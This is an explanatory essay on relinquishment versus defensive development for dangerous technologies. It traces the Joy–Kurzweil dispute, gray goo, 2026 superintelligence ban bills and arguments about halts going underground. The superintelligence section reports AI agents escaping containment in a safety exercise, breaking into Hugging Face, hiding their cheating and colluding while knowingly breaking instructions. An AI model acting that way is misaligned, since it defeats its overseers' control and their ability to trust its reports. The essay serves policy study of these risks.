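# Relinquishment versus defensive development as responses to dangerous emerging technologies

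## How the dispute began and what each side proposes

Relinquishment and defensive development are two ways for a society to respond to a technology that could cause mass harm. Relinquishment means deciding not to develop the technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it. Defensive development means continuing the research while prioritizing technologies that detect, block or limit harm. The modern argument between them dates from April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy called for relinquishment of the most dangerous work in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, answered that autumn that abandoning whole fields would push the work underground and into less responsible hands.

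Neither man was hostile to technology. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and worked on the programming language Java. Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil thought the essay received attention because of Joy's standing as a technologist, since its warnings were not entirely new.

### The three technologies

Joy expected considerable benefits from genetic engineering, the deliberate alteration of an organism's genes. He thought that golden rice, a strain with built-in vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. His main worry was that an army, a terrorist or a laboratory accident would release an engineered plague.

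Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre. Much of what is called nanotechnology today is chemistry and materials science, but Joy meant the more ambitious version that the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which molecular machines called assemblers put atoms together to make almost any product, including more assemblers. Joy included artificial intelligence in robotics. He thought computers might be powerful enough by 2030 for a robot as intelligent as a person, and that such a robot could then build evolved copies of itself.

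Joy worried less about the power of these technologies than about their ability to copy themselves and their reliance on knowledge and commercial tools. An atomic bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make, and the chemical and biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century tended to need large facilities. State laboratories did most of that work. The new technologies, however, were being developed by companies for sale, and Joy expected that individuals or small groups would be able to misuse them with "knowledge alone".

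That last claim was premature. Joy conceded this in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), telling Casey Walker that biologists still had to do laboratory experiments, though he expected more and more of the work to move onto computers and the barrier to entry to fall until it disappeared. *A recipe for destruction* (2005), which he wrote with Kurzweil for the *New York Times*, described building a flu virus from its published genome as difficult but far from impossible. The concern is therefore better read as being about a trend toward fewer people being able to do more damage with less equipment.

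### Self-replication and gray goo

A self-replicating thing makes copies of itself, so no factory has to produce them. Joy explained this to Walker using the flu, which spreads through a sneeze and then takes over part of another person's body to make new viruses. A bomb explodes once, but the harm from a self-replicating organism or machine can grow far beyond the original release. Computer viruses also copy themselves, but Joy thought they could at worst disable a machine or a network, while the newer replicators would do damage in the physical world.

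In the extreme case Drexler described, "gray goo," assemblers that can live on ordinary materials escape, out-compete plants and bacteria, and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The replicators need not be gray or gooey. Drexler chose the name to emphasize that a replicator could win such a contest and still be worth less than a species of crabgrass. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas preferred the term "ecophagy," meaning the eating of an environment, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), a first attempt at a quantitative study of the scenario.

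Replication alarmed people because of how quickly it could consume living matter. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that the Earth's living matter contains about 10^45 carbon atoms and a single replicating nanobot (a robot the size of a large molecule) about 10^6, so it would take some 10^39 nanobots to use up all the carbon. A single nanobot could reach that number in about 130 doublings, because 2^130 is roughly 10^39. At Freitas's minimum of about 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three and a half hours.

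Kurzweil thought the process would be slower in practice, because very small machines cannot travel fast and the destruction would probably take weeks to circle the globe. But he said an attacker could get around that limit by first letting the nanobots spread thinly for weeks, using perhaps one carbon atom in every 10^15, and then setting them all to multiply where they were. The remaining growth would take about fifty doublings, or some ninety minutes.

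All of this assumes that somebody can build such a machine. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has noted the lack of consensus on whether this kind of manufacturing is feasible. Drexler himself played down the accident scenario in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that he now thought large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, so a factory could run without any that might escape. Kurzweil accepted the point but replied that armies might still want replicators and that a determined terrorist could defeat the safeguards. The paper therefore answered concerns about accidents better than concerns about deliberate misuse.

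### From *Engines of Creation* to the present

Writers have voiced fears of runaway self-copying machines since the 1910s, according to the technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, but Drexler was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular ones. He considered stopping the research through personal restraint, local bans, treaties or military force, but expected all of these to fail. Instead he proposed "active shields", automated defences that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. This early version of the defensive position also included some restraint, in the form of selective delay to hold back particular threats until the shields were ready.

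Joy read Drexler's book in the 1980s and felt good about the future. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon, and he turned to other things. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a technology conference. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that people would gain near-immortality by merging with robots. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. The next summer a physicist friend told Joy that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and was dismayed at how many of its warnings he had forgotten.

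The *Wired* essay followed in April 2000. In it, Joy argued that shields either could not be built in time or would be as dangerous as the things they guarded against, and he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a model. Kurzweil's reply, *Promise and Peril*, appeared in the trade magazine *Interactive Week* on 23 October 2000. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued at greater length against broad halts and proposed a programme of spending on defences.

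By 2005 Kurzweil and Joy were closer than their reputations suggested. In October of that year, the US government had just put the full genome of the 1918 flu virus, which killed about 50 million people, into a public database. In a joint *New York Times* article, Kurzweil and Joy called the publication "extremely foolish" and asked for international agreements to limit such releases. They also asked for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against dangerous viruses. Kurzweil was thus backing a limit on the spread of knowledge, and Joy was backing a crash programme of defence. Joy told Gregory Huang in *How much do we need to know?* (2006) that his venture-capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. He also complained that scientists were still publishing the gene sequences of pathogens.

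The focus of the dispute has since moved from nanotechnology to engineered biology and advanced AI. In 2012 flu researchers paused their work on bird flu viruses that two laboratories had made transmissible between ferrets. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That November Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out d/acc, a programme to accelerate defensive technologies that do not concentrate power. Most of the arguments still resemble those made by Joy and Kurzweil.

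### What each side proposes

Joy described the choice to Walker as one between two frames of mind. One is to put much more money into the new technologies and look for solutions to the problems each creates. The other is to ask whether society should pursue them and whether everybody should have this kind of power.

Broad relinquishment means giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up only specified dangerous things within a field and continuing the rest, as when a town bans firework rockets but still lets shops sell sparklers.

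Kurzweil took Joy to be asking for the broad kind of relinquishment, but Joy's own wording was more limited. He wanted to restrict the technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not say exactly which technologies or which knowledge, which left room for both readings. He left this out at least partly by choice, since he told Spencer Reiss in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003) that the essay would have been less striking if it had included a set of solutions.

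Kurzweil was willing to give up specific kinds of self-replicating technology. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not develop physical entities that can replicate in a natural environment. He also suggested banning replicators that carry their own copying instructions. Replicators would instead have to get the instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

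Kurzweil and Joy agreed on the size of the danger. Kurzweil wrote that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies and often ended up defending him against sceptics who thought the scenarios impossible. Both believed that technology would and should progress. Kurzweil wrote that if they disagreed, it was over "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable".

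Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about how much to give up and whether a society should rely mainly on relinquishment or on defensive technology. Joy considered relinquishment the only realistic alternative and wanted to enforce it by inspecting commercial research on an unprecedented scale. Kurzweil saw a few narrow prohibitions as one safeguard among several, and expected defensive technology to provide most of the protection.

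A moratorium is a halt intended to be temporary, usually until stated conditions are met. Kurzweil accepted that well-defined moratoriums might sometimes be necessary, citing the pause in gene-splicing experiments that led to the Asilomar safety guidelines of 1975.

Defensive development is like continuing to cook with gas but installing a leak alarm and a shut-off valve. In 2005, Kurzweil's list of defenses against biological threats included antiviral drugs and random blood testing around the world to catch unknown pathogens early.

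Two more terms describe conditions that make either policy easier or harder. A dual-use technology can be used for benefit or protection, but also for harm. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is both a fertiliser and an ingredient in truck bombs. Joy acknowledged that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, which makes it hard to ban only the harmful uses. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against such attacks. Graffiti favours the attacker because spraying a wall takes a minute and cleaning it can take an afternoon.

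### The questions of fact that divide them

Values account for some of the disagreement, such as how much privacy or medical progress a person would trade for safety. Much of the rest turns on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Does a halt end dangerous projects, or does it move them to secret places and less careful people?
- When states and scientists have promised to give up dangerous work, how often have they kept the promise?
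- Can defences keep pace with attacks, given that a defender may have to stop every one and an attacker needs only one to succeed?
- Does research on defences itself create the dangerous knowledge, organisms or machines that it sets out to counter?
- Can outsiders check that a halt is holding, and how much surveillance would each approach need?
- How much does a delay cost in cures and other benefits that arrive late, and how much safety does the extra time buy?

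## The case for giving up the most dangerous technologies

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. One was to spread humanity into space, and he objected that this would leave most people behind and that the settlers would probably take their problems with them. The other was to build defences. His argument, in roughly his own terms, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A single accident or attack with a self-copying technology could be final.
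2. Nobody can recall knowledge once it is out. Uranium needs mining and refining, but anyone can copy an idea.
3. Nobody can build shields against these technologies in time.
4. Building the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guard against.
5. The only realistic course left is to limit the development of the technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

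### How the premises support the conclusion

The usual ways of making a technology safe don't work if a single accident could be final. Engineers learned to build safer steam boilers partly by studying the ones that blew up, and courts can make a careless manufacturer pay for the damage. Joy cited a paper by David Forrest, who pointed out that no nanotechnology developer could ever pay for destroying the biosphere, so legal liability could not keep the risk down and only government regulation was left. Joy took his estimates of the risk from the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and from Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both are personal guesses, but the argument does not depend on a precise number, because even a few percent would be alarming if the loss were permanent.

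The premise about knowledge implies a deadline for deciding to give up a technology. Joy took this lesson from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but the physicists continued after Germany surrendered, mostly because of momentum, Joy thought. In 1946 the United States proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The plan failed, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had the bomb. The atomic bomb at least required a large and difficult final test, which offered a clear last chance to stop. Joy thought the breakthrough to self-replication might come without one, as suddenly as the first cloning of a mammal.

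Joy's evidence against shields came mainly from missile defence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration proposed a system to protect the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who was privy to discussions of the project, thought that local defences built at vast expense might let through only a few percent of the missiles, but that a national umbrella was nonsense. He guessed that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the work would produce even worse weapons. Joy added that Drexler's nanotechnological shield might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body. He said little more about genetics and robotics than that similar difficulties apply.

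The case for relinquishment depends most on the premise that shields cannot be ready in time. If a good shield could be ready before an attack, a leak of dangerous knowledge would be survivable and relinquishment would no longer be the only realistic option. Joy could still object that the shields are themselves too dangerous, but he supported this with only one hypothetical machine and Clarke's guess. If both objections fail, the argument supports only a delay until defences are ready, which is close to what Drexler proposed in 1986.

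Missile defence is also a poor guide to defending against the other threats. It has minutes to work and must stop nearly every warhead. An epidemic spreads over weeks, and vaccines or quarantine can save many people without preventing every infection. Joy's timing premise is more convincing for fast-replicating nanotechnology, which nobody has built, than for engineered disease.

The case for a halt also rests on the unstated premise that it would last. If a single release could leave no chance of recovery, a halt that ends 95 percent of dangerous projects has the same weakness as a shield that stops 95 percent of missiles. Joy judged his own proposal more leniently than its rival. He rejected shields because they would leak, but called verifying a halt "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one".

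### What Joy thought would make it workable

Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions. He was drawn to the reasoning that such weapons take enormous effort to develop but are easy to copy, so an American programme would have done the hard part for hostile states and terrorists. The country was therefore safer without the weapons even if nobody else gave them up. Joy thought that advances in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would also be hard to develop and easy to copy.

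He hoped such decisions could become a habit. He counted the 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons as earlier steps. He also suggested cutting the world's nuclear arsenal to 100 weapons, which he estimated would have roughly the destructive power used in all of the Second World War. He admitted this would be politically difficult, since the US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

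The comparison with biological weapons is limited because governments made those weapons in their own programmes and could close the programmes by order, whereas companies were developing Joy's three technologies for sale. Joy saw this, and it shaped his account of verification, which means checking that those who agreed to stop have stopped. He thought verification gets harder in proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to verify because its civil and military uses were reasonably separate and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. Verifying the new technologies would require inspections of computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would have to be far more transparent about their research, and Joy thought they would accept this only if governments found new ways to protect their intellectual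 property.

Inspectors would also need help from the people doing the work. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary, even if doing so harmed them personally. He was following Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving physicists of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Joy wrote that he too would be obliged to stop making more reliable software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous.

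Joy was fairly open about the drawbacks of relinquishment. People would lose some privacy and freedom of action, companies would lose some secrecy, and science would give up part of its tradition of open access to knowledge. He expected strong resistance. He also accepted slower progress toward greater wealth and longer lives, arguing that people's material needs are limited and that neither growth nor near-immortality guarantees happiness. Slower progress is easier to accept for gadgets than for medicine. Joy himself thought genetic engineering might soon treat or cure most diseases, but he did not estimate how many people would die waiting for a cure that relinquishment had delayed.

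### The proposed ban on superintelligent AI

The most prominent call for relinquishment today concerns superintelligence, AI that surpasses people across most or all intellectual tasks. Joy's essay already contained a version of the argument, quoting the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. Moravec wrote that northern mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years after a land bridge connected North and South America. He expected robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market.

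In October 2025 an open letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included leading AI scientists and political figures as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed a draft treaty. It started from the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The drafters believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

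Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, argued for a ban in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 and again that September in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti's argument against relying on defence begins with how superintelligence differs from earlier weapons. A person decides whether to use a nuclear weapon, but a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any country's security institutions. Miotti calls this the ultimate principal-agent problem, the problem of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you want. A homeowner who knows nothing about plumbing has a mild version of it with a plumber, but it becomes much worse if the agent is far more capable than everyone who might supervise it.

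Alignment research aims to solve this by making AI systems do what people want, but Miotti sees no solution in sight. Developers train these systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, and cannot see how they work inside. In Persuasion he cited Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that researchers understand perhaps three percent of what happens in an AI model. Even if one laboratory found a solution, a less careful one could go ahead without it.

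People could not stop an AI system that outclassed them, and an AI powerful enough to stop it would raise the same problem of control. Joy made a similar objection, that a shield may be as dangerous as the threat, but it is better founded here because the defence would need the capability that the ban would cover.

Recent incidents give the argument some support. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the models tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reported that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models. These cases show that current containment methods can fail. They are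 weaker evidence that no defence could ever work, because the success of a defence depends on how far ahead of its defenders a system gets and how much warning they have.

Governments could monitor compliance with a superintelligence ban more easily than with Joy's proposal. Joy feared technologies that would require only knowledge, whereas training an advanced AI system takes scarce chips and data centres that use as much power as a small city. Miotti expects this advantage to shrink as algorithms improve and hardware gets smaller.

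This is partly why Miotti thinks slowing down is not enough. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti replied that this would do nothing about the threat of extinction. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building it later only postpones the disaster, and by then it may take so little computing power that nobody can enforce a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar point when he said that the driver of a car heading for a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator.

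Miotti's claim that a slowdown does nothing is too strong. A slowdown would help if researchers used the time to solve the control problem or governments used it to agree on a ban. The stronger version of the argument is that a slowdown includes no rule for when to stop. A laboratory that slows down still intends to build the system, whether or not anyone has learned to control it by then.

### The bills of September 2026

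On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, in the British parliament. It would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to promote an international ban. More than 70 parliamentarians from several parties have urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it, according to Miotti. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted that private member's bills like this one very rarely become law, because parliament gives them little time.

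The American proposal is much more detailed. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate and the House on 23 and 24 September. It has three main restrictions:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** Nobody could develop or deploy it, and a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any that existed.
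- **A permanent ban on "precursor" systems.** These are systems with any of six listed characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence.
- **A temporary pause on advanced AI.** The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Companies would then need its approval to deploy advanced systems.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that the House bill's pause would cover AI systems trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold the head of the department would adjust every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

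Some individuals who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors compared the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Some people inside the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted two who had endorsed it, an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer acting in a personal capacity. Earlier that month an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is close to what Joy hoped scientists would do, though no professional oath backs it.

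As of November 2026, both bills were still in committee. The sponsors' chances in Congress improved that month when Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Representative Yassamin Ansari has asked for the ban to top the party's agenda from the first day. But President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

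### Whether the ban is broad or fine-grained

Advocates describe the ban as fine-grained. Miotti wants other AI development to continue for defence, science and the economy. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). How much development would continue depends on the definition of superintelligence, and the proposals use several. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, defines it more broadly than the later press release, which was reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

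| Source | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, early September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
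| Press release of 23 September 2026, in Orlando Advocate | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Miotti | Swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control |

A system could match people at a broad range of tasks without exceeding them at most tasks, so the change during September narrowed the ban considerably. The later wording still does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best expert in each field, and an AI system would pass the first test long before the second. Miotti's definition avoids this ambiguity because it is based on the danger itself, but a regulator could not easily apply it in advance. Nobody can be sure that a system is uncontrollable until it exists, at which point the ban has already failed.

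A workable law therefore has to prohibit something that inspectors can recognize earlier, which is the purpose of the bill's precursor list. The first item is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the listed traits, even inside the company that made it.

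Critics object that AI systems already have these traits. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen pointed out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are on the bill's list. Schlangen also cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill covers systems that automate research at any speed. Because the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, a developer who was unsure about a model's abilities would have good reason to abandon it.

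Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* took a milder view, saying the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is compatible with Schlangen's reading, since smaller and more specialized systems could continue if they lacked the listed traits, while the most capable general-purpose models would probably be illegal. Some groups that worry about superintelligence also have reservations about the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said a more measured approach was necessary.

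On the evidence so far, the ban Miotti describes aims to be fine-grained, while the Sanders–Casar bill comes closer to broad relinquishment of frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. Careless drafting explains only part of this difference. Forbidden and legitimate work are also hard to tell apart, because much the same abilities make a general-purpose model useful to a programmer or a biologist and bring it closer to superintelligence. By Joy's own rule, this overlap also makes a ban hard to verify.

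Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. In November he told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Such a bill could leave most uses of AI alone, but it would need to specify how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement. Asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and, as Reason noted, does not define it.

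## The argument that a halt drives dangerous work underground

In his 2000 reply to Joy, Kurzweil wrote that abandoning whole areas of technology would push them underground, where development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". He thought this would give less stable and less responsible people, such as terrorists, a monopoly on the deadly expertise.

According to the underground argument, a halt makes dangerous work more hazardous by moving it to people who work in secret or are less responsible. This goes further than the complaint that some people would evade a halt. A halt that some people evade can still reduce the danger, but if Kurzweil is right, it can also increase it.

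### From Kurzweil to Buterin

Kurzweil's version starts from the belief that nobody could stop these technologies. He saw nanotechnology as the result of a trend toward smaller machines in every industry. Many separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons, so there was no central programme to close. He repeated the argument in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), an exchange with Michael Dertouzos of MIT, who also opposed relinquishment, but because he thought people were too bad at judging where technologies lead to know which ones to give up. By 2005 Kurzweil had added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop all progress. He thought even that would probably fail, because the underground work would favour destructive uses while the responsible researchers who might have built defences would lack the tools.

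The philosopher Max More compared relinquishment to disarmament in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought six billion people would obviously never all agree to give up such useful technologies. Countries had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he noted, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If only some people gave the technologies up, he argued, they would disarm themselves and leave the power with the hateful and the authoritarian.

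The futurist Jamais Cascio, who had debated Joy in April 2000, argued in *Open the Future* (2004) that controls drive powerful technologies into the hands of secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations. His examples were the US National Security Agency, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the seed company Monsanto. He also thought that no nation would risk falling behind its competitors, whatever treaties it had signed. He proposed publishing the research so that as many people as possible could look for dangers and work on defences.

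Buterin made a more recent version of the argument in his blog post *d/acc* (2025). He wrote that outside a totalitarian world "not advancing is unstable", because whoever cheats the most while keeping plausible deniability will get ahead. On this version, competitors are enough to make a halt fail, even without terrorists. Buterin's position is also more moderate than Kurzweil's. He accepts that holding back can work for a time in some areas, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but does not think it can work forever.

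### How a halt could backfire

These writers run together five mechanisms, and each one depends on different facts.

The simplest version of the argument is that responsible people obey a halt and reckless people carry on. This requires that the halt bind mainly the careful, and that the reckless be able to continue without the colleagues, published results and suppliers that a legal field gave them. Even then, the change in who does the work doesn't by itself raise the total danger. Suppose that nine careful laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and one reckless laboratory has a 10 percent chance. The risks add up to about 19 percent. If the nine careful laboratories close, the average risk per laboratory rises from about 2 percent to 10 percent, but the total risk falls to 10 percent.

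Secret work also escapes inspectors, safety committees and outside critics, so a laboratory may become more dangerous once it goes into hiding. This argument assumes that open oversight does some good. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gave a reason to doubt that. When critics challenged them, scientists altering flu viruses tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Armstrong thought these tools suited ordinary research but were not designed for a small chance of an enormous disaster. Going underground would reduce safety less for a project with such weak supervision. Kurzweil himself noted in 2005 that the computer industry had kept computer viruses under control without any regulation, which suggests that his case depends more on open knowledge than on official oversight.

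Work can also move to a more permissive country, if that country has the necessary scientists and equipment and the project is valuable enough to justify the move. Fukuyama (2002) reported in *Gene Regime* that most German pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies had moved their laboratories to Britain, the United States and other countries because Germany limited genetic research more tightly than they did. But this work had not gone underground. Britain had one of the world's clearest legal frameworks for research on embryos and cloning. A move like this defeats the purpose of a national ban without necessarily making the work less safe.

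Governments can continue in secret, and their secret work is harder to deal with because they control the police and can classify what they do. Buterin expects any government that passes an AI safety law to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. A secret programme becomes attractive when a government expects not to be caught or thinks the prize is worth the risk of exposure. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the effect of weak detection. It assumes that the yearly rate of covert attempts to build a bomb rises from 5 percent to as much as 20 percent once AI helps bomb-makers decisively more than it helps inspectors. This can more than triple the cumulative risk over ten years in the scenario with the most powerful AI, but makes no difference in the scenario with limited AI. Because the fourfold rise is an assumption, the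 model is evidence of how much depends on detection but only weak evidence of how many governments would cheat.

Finally, a halt may deprive defenders of knowledge they need. Cascio drew a comparison with computer viruses, arguing that keeping the public ignorant of how software works does not stop viruses from spreading, whereas open code lets many users find and fix the flaws. He admitted that terrorists and dictators would also use the open information, but expected defenders to outnumber them. A halt does this kind of damage only if the defences depend on the forbidden work and the rules contain no workable exemption for it. A ban on building a self-copying machine, for instance, could still allow research on how to detect one.

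### A break-even test

None of these writers put numbers on the argument, but some simple arithmetic helps to show when it succeeds. Imagine a set of projects that each have a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Three quantities describe what a halt does to them:

- **c, the share stopped**, is the fraction of dangerous projects that the halt ends.
- **k, the hazard factor**, is how many times likelier a project that continues in secret is to cause a catastrophe than the same project in the open.
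- **d, the harm factor**, is how many times worse a catastrophe is because the halt also stopped work on defences.

After the halt, a fraction 1 − c of the projects remain. Each is k times as likely to cause a catastrophe, and each catastrophe is d times as bad. Expected harm means the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its size, so the halt lowers it only if

(1 − c) × k × d < 1

Suppose a halt ends 90 percent of projects, the rest become five times as hazardous, and defences are unaffected. Then c = 0.9, k = 5 and d = 1, so the result is 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 and the expected harm halves. If the halt also weakens defensive work so much that a catastrophe is three times as bad, then d = 3, the result is 1.5, and the expected harm rises by half. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a halt can end most projects and still increase expected harm.

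By the same inequality, a halt needs to stop more than 1 − 1/(k × d) of the work. This threshold is 80 percent in the example where defences survive and about 93 percent in the one where they are weakened.

| Mechanism | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| The responsible leave and the reckless remain | Lowers c, if c counts danger and not just projects |
| Oversight and safety practice disappear | Raises k |
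| Work moves to permissive countries | Lowers c, and raises k if the new host is laxer |
| States continue in secret | Lowers c and usually raises k |
| Defenders lose the knowledge they need | Raises d |

The test doesn't account for the effect of losing the responsible people, because it treats all projects as equally dangerous. This effect is not a rise in k, since k compares a project with itself before and after it goes into hiding, and the reckless laboratory was already reckless before the halt. In the example with ten laboratories, closing the nine careful ones ends 90 percent of the projects but removes only about 47 percent of the risk. If c is 0.47, doubling the hazard at the remaining laboratory is enough to make the halt slightly harmful.

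The test also works only for small probabilities, since a project with a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster can't become five times as likely to cause one. And it leaves out the benefits lost by halting the work.

It does help explain why Kurzweil could oppose broad bans and accept narrow ones. People who break a narrow ban also go underground, and More expected less cautious developers to refuse even fine-grained relinquishment. But a narrow ban leaves most of the field working openly, including the people who build defences, so d should stay close to 1. If d were 1 and the ban removed nine-tenths of the danger, it would backfire only if secrecy made the remaining work more than ten times as hazardous.

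### The unilateralist's curse

A voluntary halt can fail even if everyone involved is responsible. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered groups that all want what is best for everyone and could each carry out a project alone. Each group has to estimate whether the project would do more good than harm, and some will be too optimistic. The most optimistic group decides the outcome, because only one has to go ahead. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one will go ahead by mistake.

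If N groups each have an independent chance p of proceeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 20 groups with a 5 percent chance each, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

One of the paper's examples is Australia's wild rabbits, which many people could have introduced in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin wasn't reckless in the way Kurzweil's terrorists are. The curse predicts that the group that breaks a voluntary halt will be the one most optimistic about the project, which may well be a respectable laboratory.

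National laws do not remove the problem if several countries could host the work. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) noted in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that the nation that thinks most highly of a project is then the most likely to allow it. A treaty can have the reverse problem if it takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it, because a single government that underrates the treaty can then block it.

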